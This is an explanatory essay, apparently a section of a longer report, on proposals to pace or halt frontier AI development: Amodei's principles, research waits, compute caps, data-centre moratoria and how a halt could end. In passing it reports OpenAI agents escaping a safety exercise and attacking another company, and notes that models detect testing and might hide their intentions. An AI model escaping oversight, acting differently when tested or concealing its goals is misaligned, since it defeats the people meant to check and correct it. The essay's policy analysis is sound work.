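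| Embedded evaluators | Whether they have an employee's access | Whether the company's safeguards are adequate |
| A wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next | How many days have passed, and how much stronger the model is | Whether to lengthen the wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Whether a model has reached a capability threshold | Whether safety and security have kept up |

If nobody could make any of the judgements in the last column, only the wait would still slow a company down. Risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators would still produce information of some value. Evaluators could also check whether a company's safeguards work as it describes them, which requires access and patience more than a theory of safe AI. But these measures would slow the company down only if somebody could decide that the findings were bad enough to justify it.

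The second of Amodei's five principles would let the government block a model's release, internal use or training if it presented an "unacceptable risk to the public" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A good process can specify whom officials should consult and how a company can appeal, but officials would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

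Anthropic apparently tried to set a threshold for blocking AI models in a confidential draft that Politico obtained in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that the draft would let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These numbers are as definite as the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, but they apply to a forecast. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of causing $10 billion in damage. The possible damage is ten times the threshold, but the expected damage is $10 million, a hundredth of the threshold. A law would have to specify which figure counts, and officials would still need to know whether the chance was one in a thousand or one in ten.

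As Parekh (2026) summarises it in *AI*, the fifth principle would bar a model that reached certain capability thresholds from training or use unless safety and security had improved to match. Despite its name, the principle does not limit speed. The thresholds are limits on capability, so applying them before training requires predicting what a model will be able to do, which is difficult. The requirement for matching improvements is a certification rule. If nobody can say what improvement matches a given gain in capability, the thresholds will either halt development or become a formality, depending on who has the burden of proof.

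Amodei's outline relies on the judgements that Russell said in 2019 nobody could make, but it also gives people the job of making them. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supports the blocking power but expects contested decisions whenever officials use it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) sees such decisions as unavoidable because so little is known about assessing these risks, but he prefers them to letting companies weigh the public's risk against their own profits.

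### How a wait slows research

The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, which Amodei described as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data. At the other, which he called full recursive self-improvement, models would build their own successors without any human understanding what they were doing. He thought that AI might soon be capable of this and that any company would be reckless to allow it. To draw a line between the two, he suggested that for the first 60 to 90 days, companies should not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

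A simple model shows what the wait does. Suppose researchers assisted by a new model work s times as fast as they did with the old one. During a wait of W days they continue with the old model, so they get through work that would have taken W/s days with the new one. The next model therefore arrives late by

D = W × (1 − 1/s)

days, as long as the old model would not have finished the job during the wait.

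| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

The rule slows a company's research only slightly when its new model barely helps with that research, and much more when the model would have sped it up dramatically. This is useful because people fear a dramatic speedup, and the regulator doesn't need to know the size of the speedup for the rule to work. The delays also add up, since every new generation has to wait.

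Lifland's group used a much more detailed model, which generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. In it, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the arrival of AI that matches the best human AI researchers by a median of about two months, and of AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that both figures are very uncertain. The modeled rule is also stricter than Amodei's, which applies only to models with "significantly" greater capabilities. A company may improve a model in ten small steps, so legislators would need to specify whether those steps together count as significant. The word "greatly" in the Sanders bill raises the same problem.

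Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, offers two possible limits on which models companies may use for AI research. One would forbid models less than six months old, and the other would forbid models made after January 2026. An inspector could apply either limit with a reliable record of when each model was finished, but someone would still have to decide which uses count as AI research. For example, a model that looks for security flaws in a company's training code is doing security work, but it may also make the code faster for researchers.

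Unlike the other restrictions considered so far, a fixed-length wait needs no exit condition. After 90 days the company may use its model, even if no one has learned anything about it. This spares the regulator from having to certify the model, but it is also the rule's main weakness, because the rule guarantees only time. Any decision about the model still depends on evaluators using that time and on the power to block the model's use.

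### What Anthropic did on its own

Amodei announced that Anthropic had begun to follow his principles without waiting for Congress. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research to make later models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff were moving to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens had already done so.

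Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company's progress on safety and security by January was unsatisfactory. Anyone can therefore check whether the delay lasts its minimum length, but when it ends after that depends on Anthropic's judgment of its own work.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), published less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, attributed the gap to pressure from competitors and investors. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might become longer. He also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that doesn't comply can put the public at risk.

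In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes the CEO as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thought the true figure was probably slightly higher.

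Both can be right because they measure different things. Six weeks is a large part of a company's lead over its rivals. But Anthropic's researchers kept working, so when pretraining begins in January they will have better methods than they had in November and can make up most of the lost time. According to felipecalerof, the final training run takes only about 10 percent of the computing power a company uses for research and development, and the delay did not affect the other 90 percent. The same group estimates that the 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over the research. The wait would then delay the automated researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four.

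### Cutting the share of computing power spent on research

If research drives progress, a regulator can limit it directly. Two of Lifland's colleagues, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, published a scheme for doing so on 17 November. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen 2026) would have each company keep a log of everything its chips do. Each entry would record a job's chip-hours and details such as who ran it, on what kind of chip, and with which code and data. The company would sort the jobs into categories and convert the hours to a common unit, because an hour on a new chip is worth several on an old one. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify.

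The company would then shift computing power away from research that makes AI more capable. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with the following figures.

| Use of the company's computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development that adds to capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
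| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research and development that adds little or nothing to capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work, including the part of customer service that feeds back into training, falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. The company doesn't have to switch off any chips, and it can sell far more of its computing power to customers, which makes the cut easier to bear than a halt. The 20 percent is only an example on a sliding scale, and Dean and Larsen don't derive it from a level of risk.

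How much this would slow AI is uncertain. In Tadepalli's model, where progress varies with experimental compute to the power 0.45, cutting the compute from 66 to 20 percent of the total, with the same labour, would reduce the speed of progress to

(20 / 66)^0.45 ≈ 0.58

of what it was. The actual slowdown would be larger at a company where AI agents do much of the research, because running those agents counts towards the 20 percent as well. Introducing the scheme in a post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration as AI improves AI, by a year. They expect a year to be too little to prevent disaster, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

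A cap on the share of computing power used for research also weakens as a company grows. If the company's total computing power increases 3.3-fold, 20 percent of the new total equals 66 percent of the old, and research has as much computing power as it did before the cap. Westover suggests a limit of zero, or of 10 percent of the computing power a company had at the end of 2026, which would fix the amount. Even a fixed amount would produce more progress each year as researchers found ways to run experiments with less computing power. Better chips would add to this effect unless the conversion to a common unit corrected for them.

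Dean and Larsen think that a determined company could defeat the basic version of the audit. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure. If that means six percentage points of a company's computing power, a reported research share of 20 percent could really be 26 percent. In Tadepalli's model, research would then run at about 66 percent of its former speed instead of 58 percent, so most of the slowdown would remain. The method is accurate enough to verify a large cut like this but not a near-total ban, because with a cap of 5 percent the same error could more than double the computing power that went into research.

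Counting chip-hours doesn't require a judgment about safety, but classifying the jobs means judging what the research is for. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. They admit that this category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably gives customers a safer product, but it also makes the model a better research assistant. Under the broad definition, that work has to fit within the 20 percent, so the rule also restricts some of the safety research that the slowdown is supposed to make time for.

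They reply that the exact definition matters little, as long as work outside the category can't have large effects on capabilities. But someone has to judge whether an effect would be large, often before the research has produced a result. The ban on research in MIRI's treaty has the same problem with much higher stakes, because a wrong decision there can bar a researcher from publishing, while a wrong decision here moves a small amount of computing power from one category to another.

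Auditors can also catch systematic mistakes without examining every job. The company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to the computing power they use. If a tenth of that computing power were in the wrong category, the chance of drawing at least one such project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent. If the share were a fiftieth, the chance would drop to about 45 percent. Mistakes would be caught at these rates only if readers could recognise a misclassified project from its description.

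For harms that grow gradually, felipecalerof would add a tax on research computing that rises as a company approaches a hard limit. A tax lets the most valuable projects continue, while a cap gives more certainty about how much computing is used. The tax would slow research less over time, because companies would be willing to pay more as research became more profitable. Collecting the tax would require the same definition of research as enforcing the cap.

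### Slowing down because nobody can certify

Westover's essay is more explicit than most proposals in using the lack of a safety standard to argue for a cap. It criticises the plan for companies to halt whenever auditors find their safety cases unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy commercial pressure to approve, and companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". A limit on research computing or a six-month lag would slow companies without requiring a safety case.

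Westover thinks that even a perfect test of each model would not be enough. Thieves could steal the methods for building a dangerous model from a company that had never used one. Rivals would also find it hard to believe a company's promise to stop later, whereas they can see what a company gives up by slowing down now. And if auditors block only deployment, companies have a reason to keep their best models for internal use, where the public learns less about them.

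This reasoning still requires a judgement about risk. Westover must claim that AI development at full speed is unsafe, and cites the Hugging Face incident and several embarrassing breaches of AI companies' security. That claim is much easier to support than a certificate of safety, but the incidents don't establish how much slower development would need to be. Six months is three times the low end of Amodei's range, and the evidence doesn't favour either figure. Westover accepts that governments should eventually use risk assessments to help set the pace, and wants them to start before the science of risk assessment has matured.

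A general slowdown might also be easier to agree on. As felipecalerof points out, some people who worry about AI fear a takeover, while others fear a gradual loss of human influence or too much power in a few hands, so they would disagree about what counts as protection. They could still agree to go slower, but they would agree on less than it seemed, because each group would want to use the time differently.

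### Capture, or too little

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he reasons that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large lab with a single family of models can absorb but businesses that build many small custom models can't.

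Amodei's framework applies only to companies at or near the frontier, so most of those businesses would be exempt unless a legislature later widened its scope. This weakens Sacks's objection. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially ones that people can download and modify, so the exemption leaves a gap. The objection also applies more to some of the five principles than to others. An audit costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, whereas a wait takes time and most hurts whoever has the model that would speed up research the most.

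Amodei's other demands count somewhat against the charge. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would probably ask for the opposite. But under the leaked threshold of $1 billion or 50 casualties, officials couldn't block many models that the public might want blocked. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa already doubted in June that Anthropic sincerely wanted to slow down. The company's delays since then are some evidence that it does, though a delay of 2 or 3 days is not much.

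Other critics think the plan is sincere but far too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz shares Amodei's views on state laws and lawsuits, but objects to the plan's assumption that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will lead its rivals to improve theirs, in a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the top of that race "woefully inadequate", and notes that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence by staying at the front. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training more powerful models entirely, according to VandeHei and Allen.

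Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States can't slow down that long alone because its lead over China is far shorter. The AI Futures Project would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

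No government had adopted any of these limits by early December. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January and had promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed.

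## What would end a halt

A government can start a halt without being able to recognise safe AI. Ending one may be much harder, because someone then has to judge whether development can safely continue, and the halt was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. This is the most serious objection to the argument for caps. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days avoids this problem because it expires on its own, but most of the other restrictions have no fixed term.

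### Four kinds of ending

| How the halt ends | Example | Does anyone need a definition of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | The six months in the 2023 pause letter | No |
| When developers reach a technical milestone | Pachocki's successor to chain-of-thought monitors | Yes, to choose the milestone |
| When experts agree | The scientific consensus in the 2025 statement | Each expert needs one, but nobody has to write it down |
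| When politicians decide | A vote to repeal the halt | Only if safety is their reason |

A fixed end date for a halt is easy to apply, but AI may be no safer when the date arrives. Politicians can also change the date. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became a permanent phase-out.

A technical milestone is useful only if reaching it would make the risk from the next system tolerable, and whoever writes the milestone has to argue that it would. Requiring expert consensus avoids the need for a written standard, since each scientist can use their own, but somebody still has to decide who counts as an expert. If 80 percent of alignment researchers at AI companies thought it safe to proceed and only 30 percent of those elsewhere agreed, the result of a poll would depend on how many people from each group were included.

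Politicians can end a halt for any reason, including an election or a recession, so the objection is too strong if it means that a halt without a safety standard can never end. The difficulty is ending it *because AI has become safe*, with evidence that people outside the companies can check.

### How the data-centre bills would end

American lawmakers who proposed halting data centre construction in 2026 had to write exit conditions. Sanders's March draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which quotes the 2025 statement, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or the dense racks AI chips need.

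The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions, one of which expressly ended the halt. The federal government would have to review AI products before release to ensure that they were "safe and effective", the American standard for medicines. Congress would have to adopt policies to prevent AI from displacing workers and to share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and local communities could reject them. Ocasio-Cortez's House bill of the same title, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has the same conditions.

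The halt would thus end with a political decision to introduce a certification rule. Congress wouldn't have to define "safe" first, because the halt would end once a system of review existed, even if no product had passed it. If it didn't define the term, the reviewing agency would have to work without a standard. The bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

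State legislators mostly chose dates. Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) summarises bills in 14 states as they stood on 8 June.

| How the halt would end | State bills |
|---|---|
| On a date or after a fixed term | Georgia (December 2028), Maine (November 2027), Michigan (April 2027), New Hampshire (one year), New York (one year), Oklahoma (November 2029), Pennsylvania (three years), South Dakota (June 2027), Vermont (2030) |
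| When officials finish a task | Minnesota (a report by the utility regulator, and not before July 2027), Virginia (all requests for grid connections fulfilled, or July 2028) |
| When the legislature acts | South Carolina (a "comprehensive oversight framework") |
| When certain conditions are met | Wisconsin |
| No end given in the summary | Maryland |

The legislatures of Maine and Vermont passed their bills, but both governors vetoed them, according to ION Analytics (2026). Maine's governor supported a moratorium in principle but objected that the bill did not exempt a project at a former mill. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, wanted to give officials time to consider regulations. The pause letter asked for time for much the same purpose.

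New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, used an executive order on 14 July to stop the state from issuing certain environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more until its Department of Public Service completes an environmental review. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that the governor's office expected the review to take up to a year. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order contains no fixed deadline. The halt ends when the department finishes the review, regardless of the findings.

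New York's legislature had passed its own bill in June, with a one-year pause and an environmental report due no sooner than 18 months after enactment. The pause could therefore end before the report came out. Governor Hochul had not signed the bill by 2 December, when *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) covered a rally for it.

These state halts are easier to end than a halt on AI development would be. They mainly respond to worries about electricity, water, noise and air pollution, which engineers can measure and compare with existing standards.

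### A certification rule whose default answer is no

In 2023, contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website that hosts discussions of AI risk, debated whether to pause AI development. Some wanted an indefinite global moratorium until it was safe to proceed. One participant replied that any real pause would still let a developer go ahead if it proved its system was safe, so the dispute was about whether development should be allowed or forbidden by default. On this view, a ban with exceptions for proven systems hardly differs from regulation by an agency like the FDA, the American drug regulator, which forbids each new product until it has reviewed the evidence.

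Under another proposal from the debate, countries would immediately pass laws banning any system larger than GPT-4 from 2025 unless an international body had reviewed it. The body could reject applications. An opponent of long pauses wanted neither version and preferred targeted rules against foreseeable harms, written once people were more familiar with the technology.

The reply is right about any halt that lets developers apply for an exception. Such a halt is a certification rule for systems above the capability cap, since regulators forbid them until somebody supplies evidence of safety. While nobody can assess a system, the halt makes developers and their customers forgo its benefits instead of exposing the public to its risks.

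Under a fixed-term pause, a company with perfect evidence of safety still has to wait. The 2025 statement's prohibition would end for careless and careful developers at the same time, whereas a drug regulator can approve one company's medicine and reject another's.

### Decades without proof

The opponent of long pauses argued that a temporary pause would probably become indefinite. If companies had to "prove" that their systems were safe, they would not manage it within six months, and perhaps not for decades or centuries, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. People who feared for their jobs could also defend the pause. The opponent saw a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose restrictions that held back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no predictable end.

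The critic took the phrase "indefinite and worldwide" from Yudkowsky, who meant it literally. But "prove" is the critic's own word, and the pause letter's standard was only safety "beyond a reasonable doubt". The critic also cited the philosophers William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom on delays of a million years or more. They were discussing humanity's long-term choices and new technology in general, so their figures aren't evidence that anyone wanted an AI pause that long.

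Later proposals have made the forecast more plausible. The 2025 statement requires broad scientific consensus. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, said in 2026 that advocates sometimes ask for a formal proof or near-complete agreement.

The critic mainly feared the enforcement that a long pause would need. One estimate of the human brain's computing power suggested that 10^24 FLOP, the limit MIRI later chose, might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. The price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, a ban that made chips eleven times as expensive would delay cheap training by only seven to ten years. The critic concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

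People who accept an indefinite halt generally agree that a solution could take decades, and they see this as a reason to stop. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls racing ahead "suicidal" because people are too far from solving alignment. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, suggest a way out, which is to use the time to make some people more intelligent than today's geniuses and have those people work on alignment.

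This calls for researchers who might be able to write a standard for safe AI, instead of the standard itself. Carlsmith expects it to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains, because scientists would have to develop the method, create the enhanced people and wait for them to do the research. Copying a human brain into a computer could give faster results once it worked, but fewer than 500 people were working directly on that. As with AI, somebody would also have to decide whether to trust the copies.

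### Ending a halt before AI is safe

If safe superintelligence would cure diseases or prevent other disasters, each year of a halt also does harm by delaying it. Carlsmith therefore rejects a very high absolute standard for ending a halt, and would compare the benefits of another year with the harms.

A simple version of the comparison goes as follows. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if development resumes now, and let Δ be the amount by which another year of safety research would lower it. Let h be the yearly risk of death or disaster that safe superintelligence would remove. Resuming now gives a chance of 1 − p of a good outcome, and waiting a year gives (1 − h)(1 − p + Δ). Waiting is better if

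Δ > h(1 − p) / (1 − h).

Suppose that research during a halt lowers p from 20 percent to 15, 12, 10.5, 9.9 and 9.6 percent over five years (these numbers are invented). The best time to end the halt then depends on which background risk people count.

| Background risk per year | What it counts | When the halt ends | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Deaths of people now alive, on Bostrom's estimate | After 2 years | 12% |
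| 0.75% | Deaths of people now alive, on Carlsmith's estimate | After 3 years | 10.5% |
| 0.1% | Other disasters that could end civilisation | After more than 5 years | Below 9.6% |

In the first two rows, the halt ends while the chance of catastrophe is still above 10 percent, which few people would call safe. So a government could decide to resume without defining safety, but it would need to estimate the danger, and nobody can measure a fall from 10.5 to 9.9 percent.

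The calculation also assumes that somebody will eventually build superintelligence. If research made no progress, Δ would be zero and the formula would favour resuming immediately, however high the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the assumption, because they would prefer that nobody ever built superintelligence under those conditions. Carlsmith thinks never building it would be a serious mistake, and he doubts that governments could enforce such a decision. He gives great weight to future generations and expects a delay of at least a few years to be worthwhile, because he thinks each early year of safety research could easily lower the risk by a percentage point.

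### Does a halt delay the research it needs?

Those early gains depend on researchers being able to do useful work during a halt. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the 2023 debate, argued that a pause would hinder this work. People rarely get a complex system right on the first attempt, so they need to test it, find its faults and try again. A pause would confine these tests to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align quite well.

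Belrose treated the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a kind of natural experiment. Researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, so they relied on theory and small experiments, and she judged that most of that work achieved little. Many later advances in alignment, such as training models on people's feedback, also made models more useful. A rule against improving capabilities might therefore block the research that could justify lifting it.

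One answer to Belrose's objection is to pause later, once models are advanced enough to learn from, as Amodei thought they were by 2026. A halt on new training would leave those models available to study. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because MIRI may be right that some of the hardest problems appear only in more capable systems.

The three years after the debate are some evidence against relying on better models alone. Developers did not pause, and researchers got systems far more capable than GPT-4 to study, but this access did not produce the missing standard. OpenAI's agents escaped a safety exercise and attacked another company, and Kaplan admitted in December 2026 that no solid science of alignment existed. Researchers might have learned even less under a pause, though nobody can observe what would have happened.

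Carlsmith agrees with Belrose that researchers need to work on real AI systems but, unlike her, also wants restraint. He prefers a series of checks to a single long pause. Developers would stop at each new level of capability, use their existing AI to help with safety research, and continue once they met the conditions for the next level. AI could do much of this research, because human alignment researchers are few and slow. The halt would have to leave enough computing power for it, which makes the halt harder to enforce than a total shutdown.

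### What piles up under a cap

An overhang is a stock of unused chips, methods or models that builds up under a cap and could produce a sudden jump in capability once the cap ends. Belrose feared such a jump because it would leave little time to notice and correct mistakes. She noted that the amount of computing power the same money could buy had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, it would be sixteen times as much after a ten-year pause that allowed work on hardware to continue.

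Larsen and colleagues compared the overhangs from three of the restrictions proposed in 2026.

| Restriction | What piles up | How it could cause a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on pretraining loss | Better training methods | Companies use several improvements in one training run |
| Moving computing power away from research | Chips that could be doing research | Companies move them back and research speeds up |
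| Delay before deploying a model | Models more capable than those in use | Companies start using the stronger models |

A loss limit gives companies a reason to keep looking for better methods, so that they are ready when the limit ends. Before then, somebody could steal the methods, or a company could break the agreement and catch up quickly. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with a temporary pause in which companies might have to use all their computing power to run existing models. That would limit the discovery of new methods, but the companies could switch the chips back to research as soon as the pause ended.

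How much an overhang matters depends partly on whether companies catch up after a halt or only return to their old rate of progress, a question AI Impacts raises in *Cruxes for overhang*. Suppose a dangerous capability would have arrived in January 2030, but governments halt progress from January 2027 to January 2029. If companies then resume at the old rate, it arrives in January 2032. If they catch up completely, it still arrives in January 2030, and people have to adapt to two years of progress in a very short time.

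Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained at first. Even if progress catches up completely, researchers have two more years with models they understand before facing stronger ones. Governments could also lift a limit gradually, for example by tripling the permitted size of training runs each year. Belrose thought this would help but not solve the problem, because the computing power developers could legally use would still grow faster than without a pause. Officials have to plan the end of a halt more carefully the longer it lasts.

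### Standards written before the science

Supporters of mandatory safety standards think governments do not need a halt. They argue that aviation, medicines and nuclear power had no mature safety science when governments began to regulate them, and that companies paid to develop it because they could not do business without meeting the regulators' standards. An AI developer that needed an independently reviewed safety case before each release might spend half its research budget on producing one. A pause would give it less reason to spend that money, because doing better safety research than its rivals would not allow it to sell anything.

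The history of medicines supports the argument. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 Americans, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962 it also required well-controlled studies of whether drugs worked, and such trials then became routine. Reactors are a more mixed example. American officials were licensing them in the 1950s, but the first comprehensive estimate of the probability of a serious accident came only in 1975. Until then, regulators relied largely on strong containment buildings and distance from cities. American nuclear capacity has hardly grown since about 1990, partly because regulators kept tightening the rules, so a demanding standard can have nearly the same effect as a halt.

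The comparison with AI is weakest where engineers and doctors learned from disasters, because nobody would survive the kind of AI disaster that Yudkowsky fears. It works better for the smaller failures of 2026, which developers could study. Testing AI is also harder than testing medicines was, because AI models are increasingly able to detect that they are being tested.

The approach also depends on the regulator's willingness to refuse approval. Companies won't have a strong incentive to produce evidence unless they need it to sell their product. Until they produce it, the default is the same as under a halt with exceptions. Supporters accept that, at its strictest, their rule would be almost a pause. They also concede that a check before release comes too late for a model that becomes dangerous during training or internal use.

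### Restraint between rivals

Carlsmith would also require safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power and commercial flight, and wants governments to be able to stop development when the evidence isn't good enough. He argues that safety research takes time, and that if people could survive only by slowing down, refusing to would amount to a plan to die. He therefore wants governments to put the means of slowing or stopping development in place now, even if they don't yet need to use them.

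He thinks rivals have more reason to cooperate than people often assume. In his example, a country faces a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to race has reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points, so a government that cares enough about survival would hold back as well. This reasoning only supports cooperation if both governments believe something like those numbers, because one that dismisses the danger may race whatever the other does.

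Within one country, ending a halt is fairly straightforward once a standard exists. A company gives its safety case to a neutral agency, which keeps the company's methods secret and approves the next step. Between the United States and China, even a perfect standard might not be enough. Inspectors would need to see how an American system worked before approving it, and some of them might be Chinese or secretly working for China. The United States would have to assume that its methods would leak, perhaps to a hidden Chinese project. A total halt requires less sharing, so the two governments might find it easier to agree to a halt than to agree on when to end it.

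Carlsmith also worries that a strict international regime could concentrate power in one government or project, or let authoritarian countries catch up with democracies. He worries less about domestic rules, because an agency can approve AI systems without controlling any, as aviation regulators approve planes without building them.

He thinks a large coalition could probably prevent anyone from building catastrophically dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he doubts it could for decades. He calculates that a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. This assumes algorithmic progress of roughly threefold a year, the rate Ho and other researchers estimated in 2024. Progress might be slower under a halt, or faster if AI did the research.

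A halt could fail before anyone met its exit condition. Carlsmith would let the standard for approval change if unapproved projects were catching up. Regulators who expected a more reckless developer to build something similar might then approve a system they had refused a year earlier, even though it was no safer.
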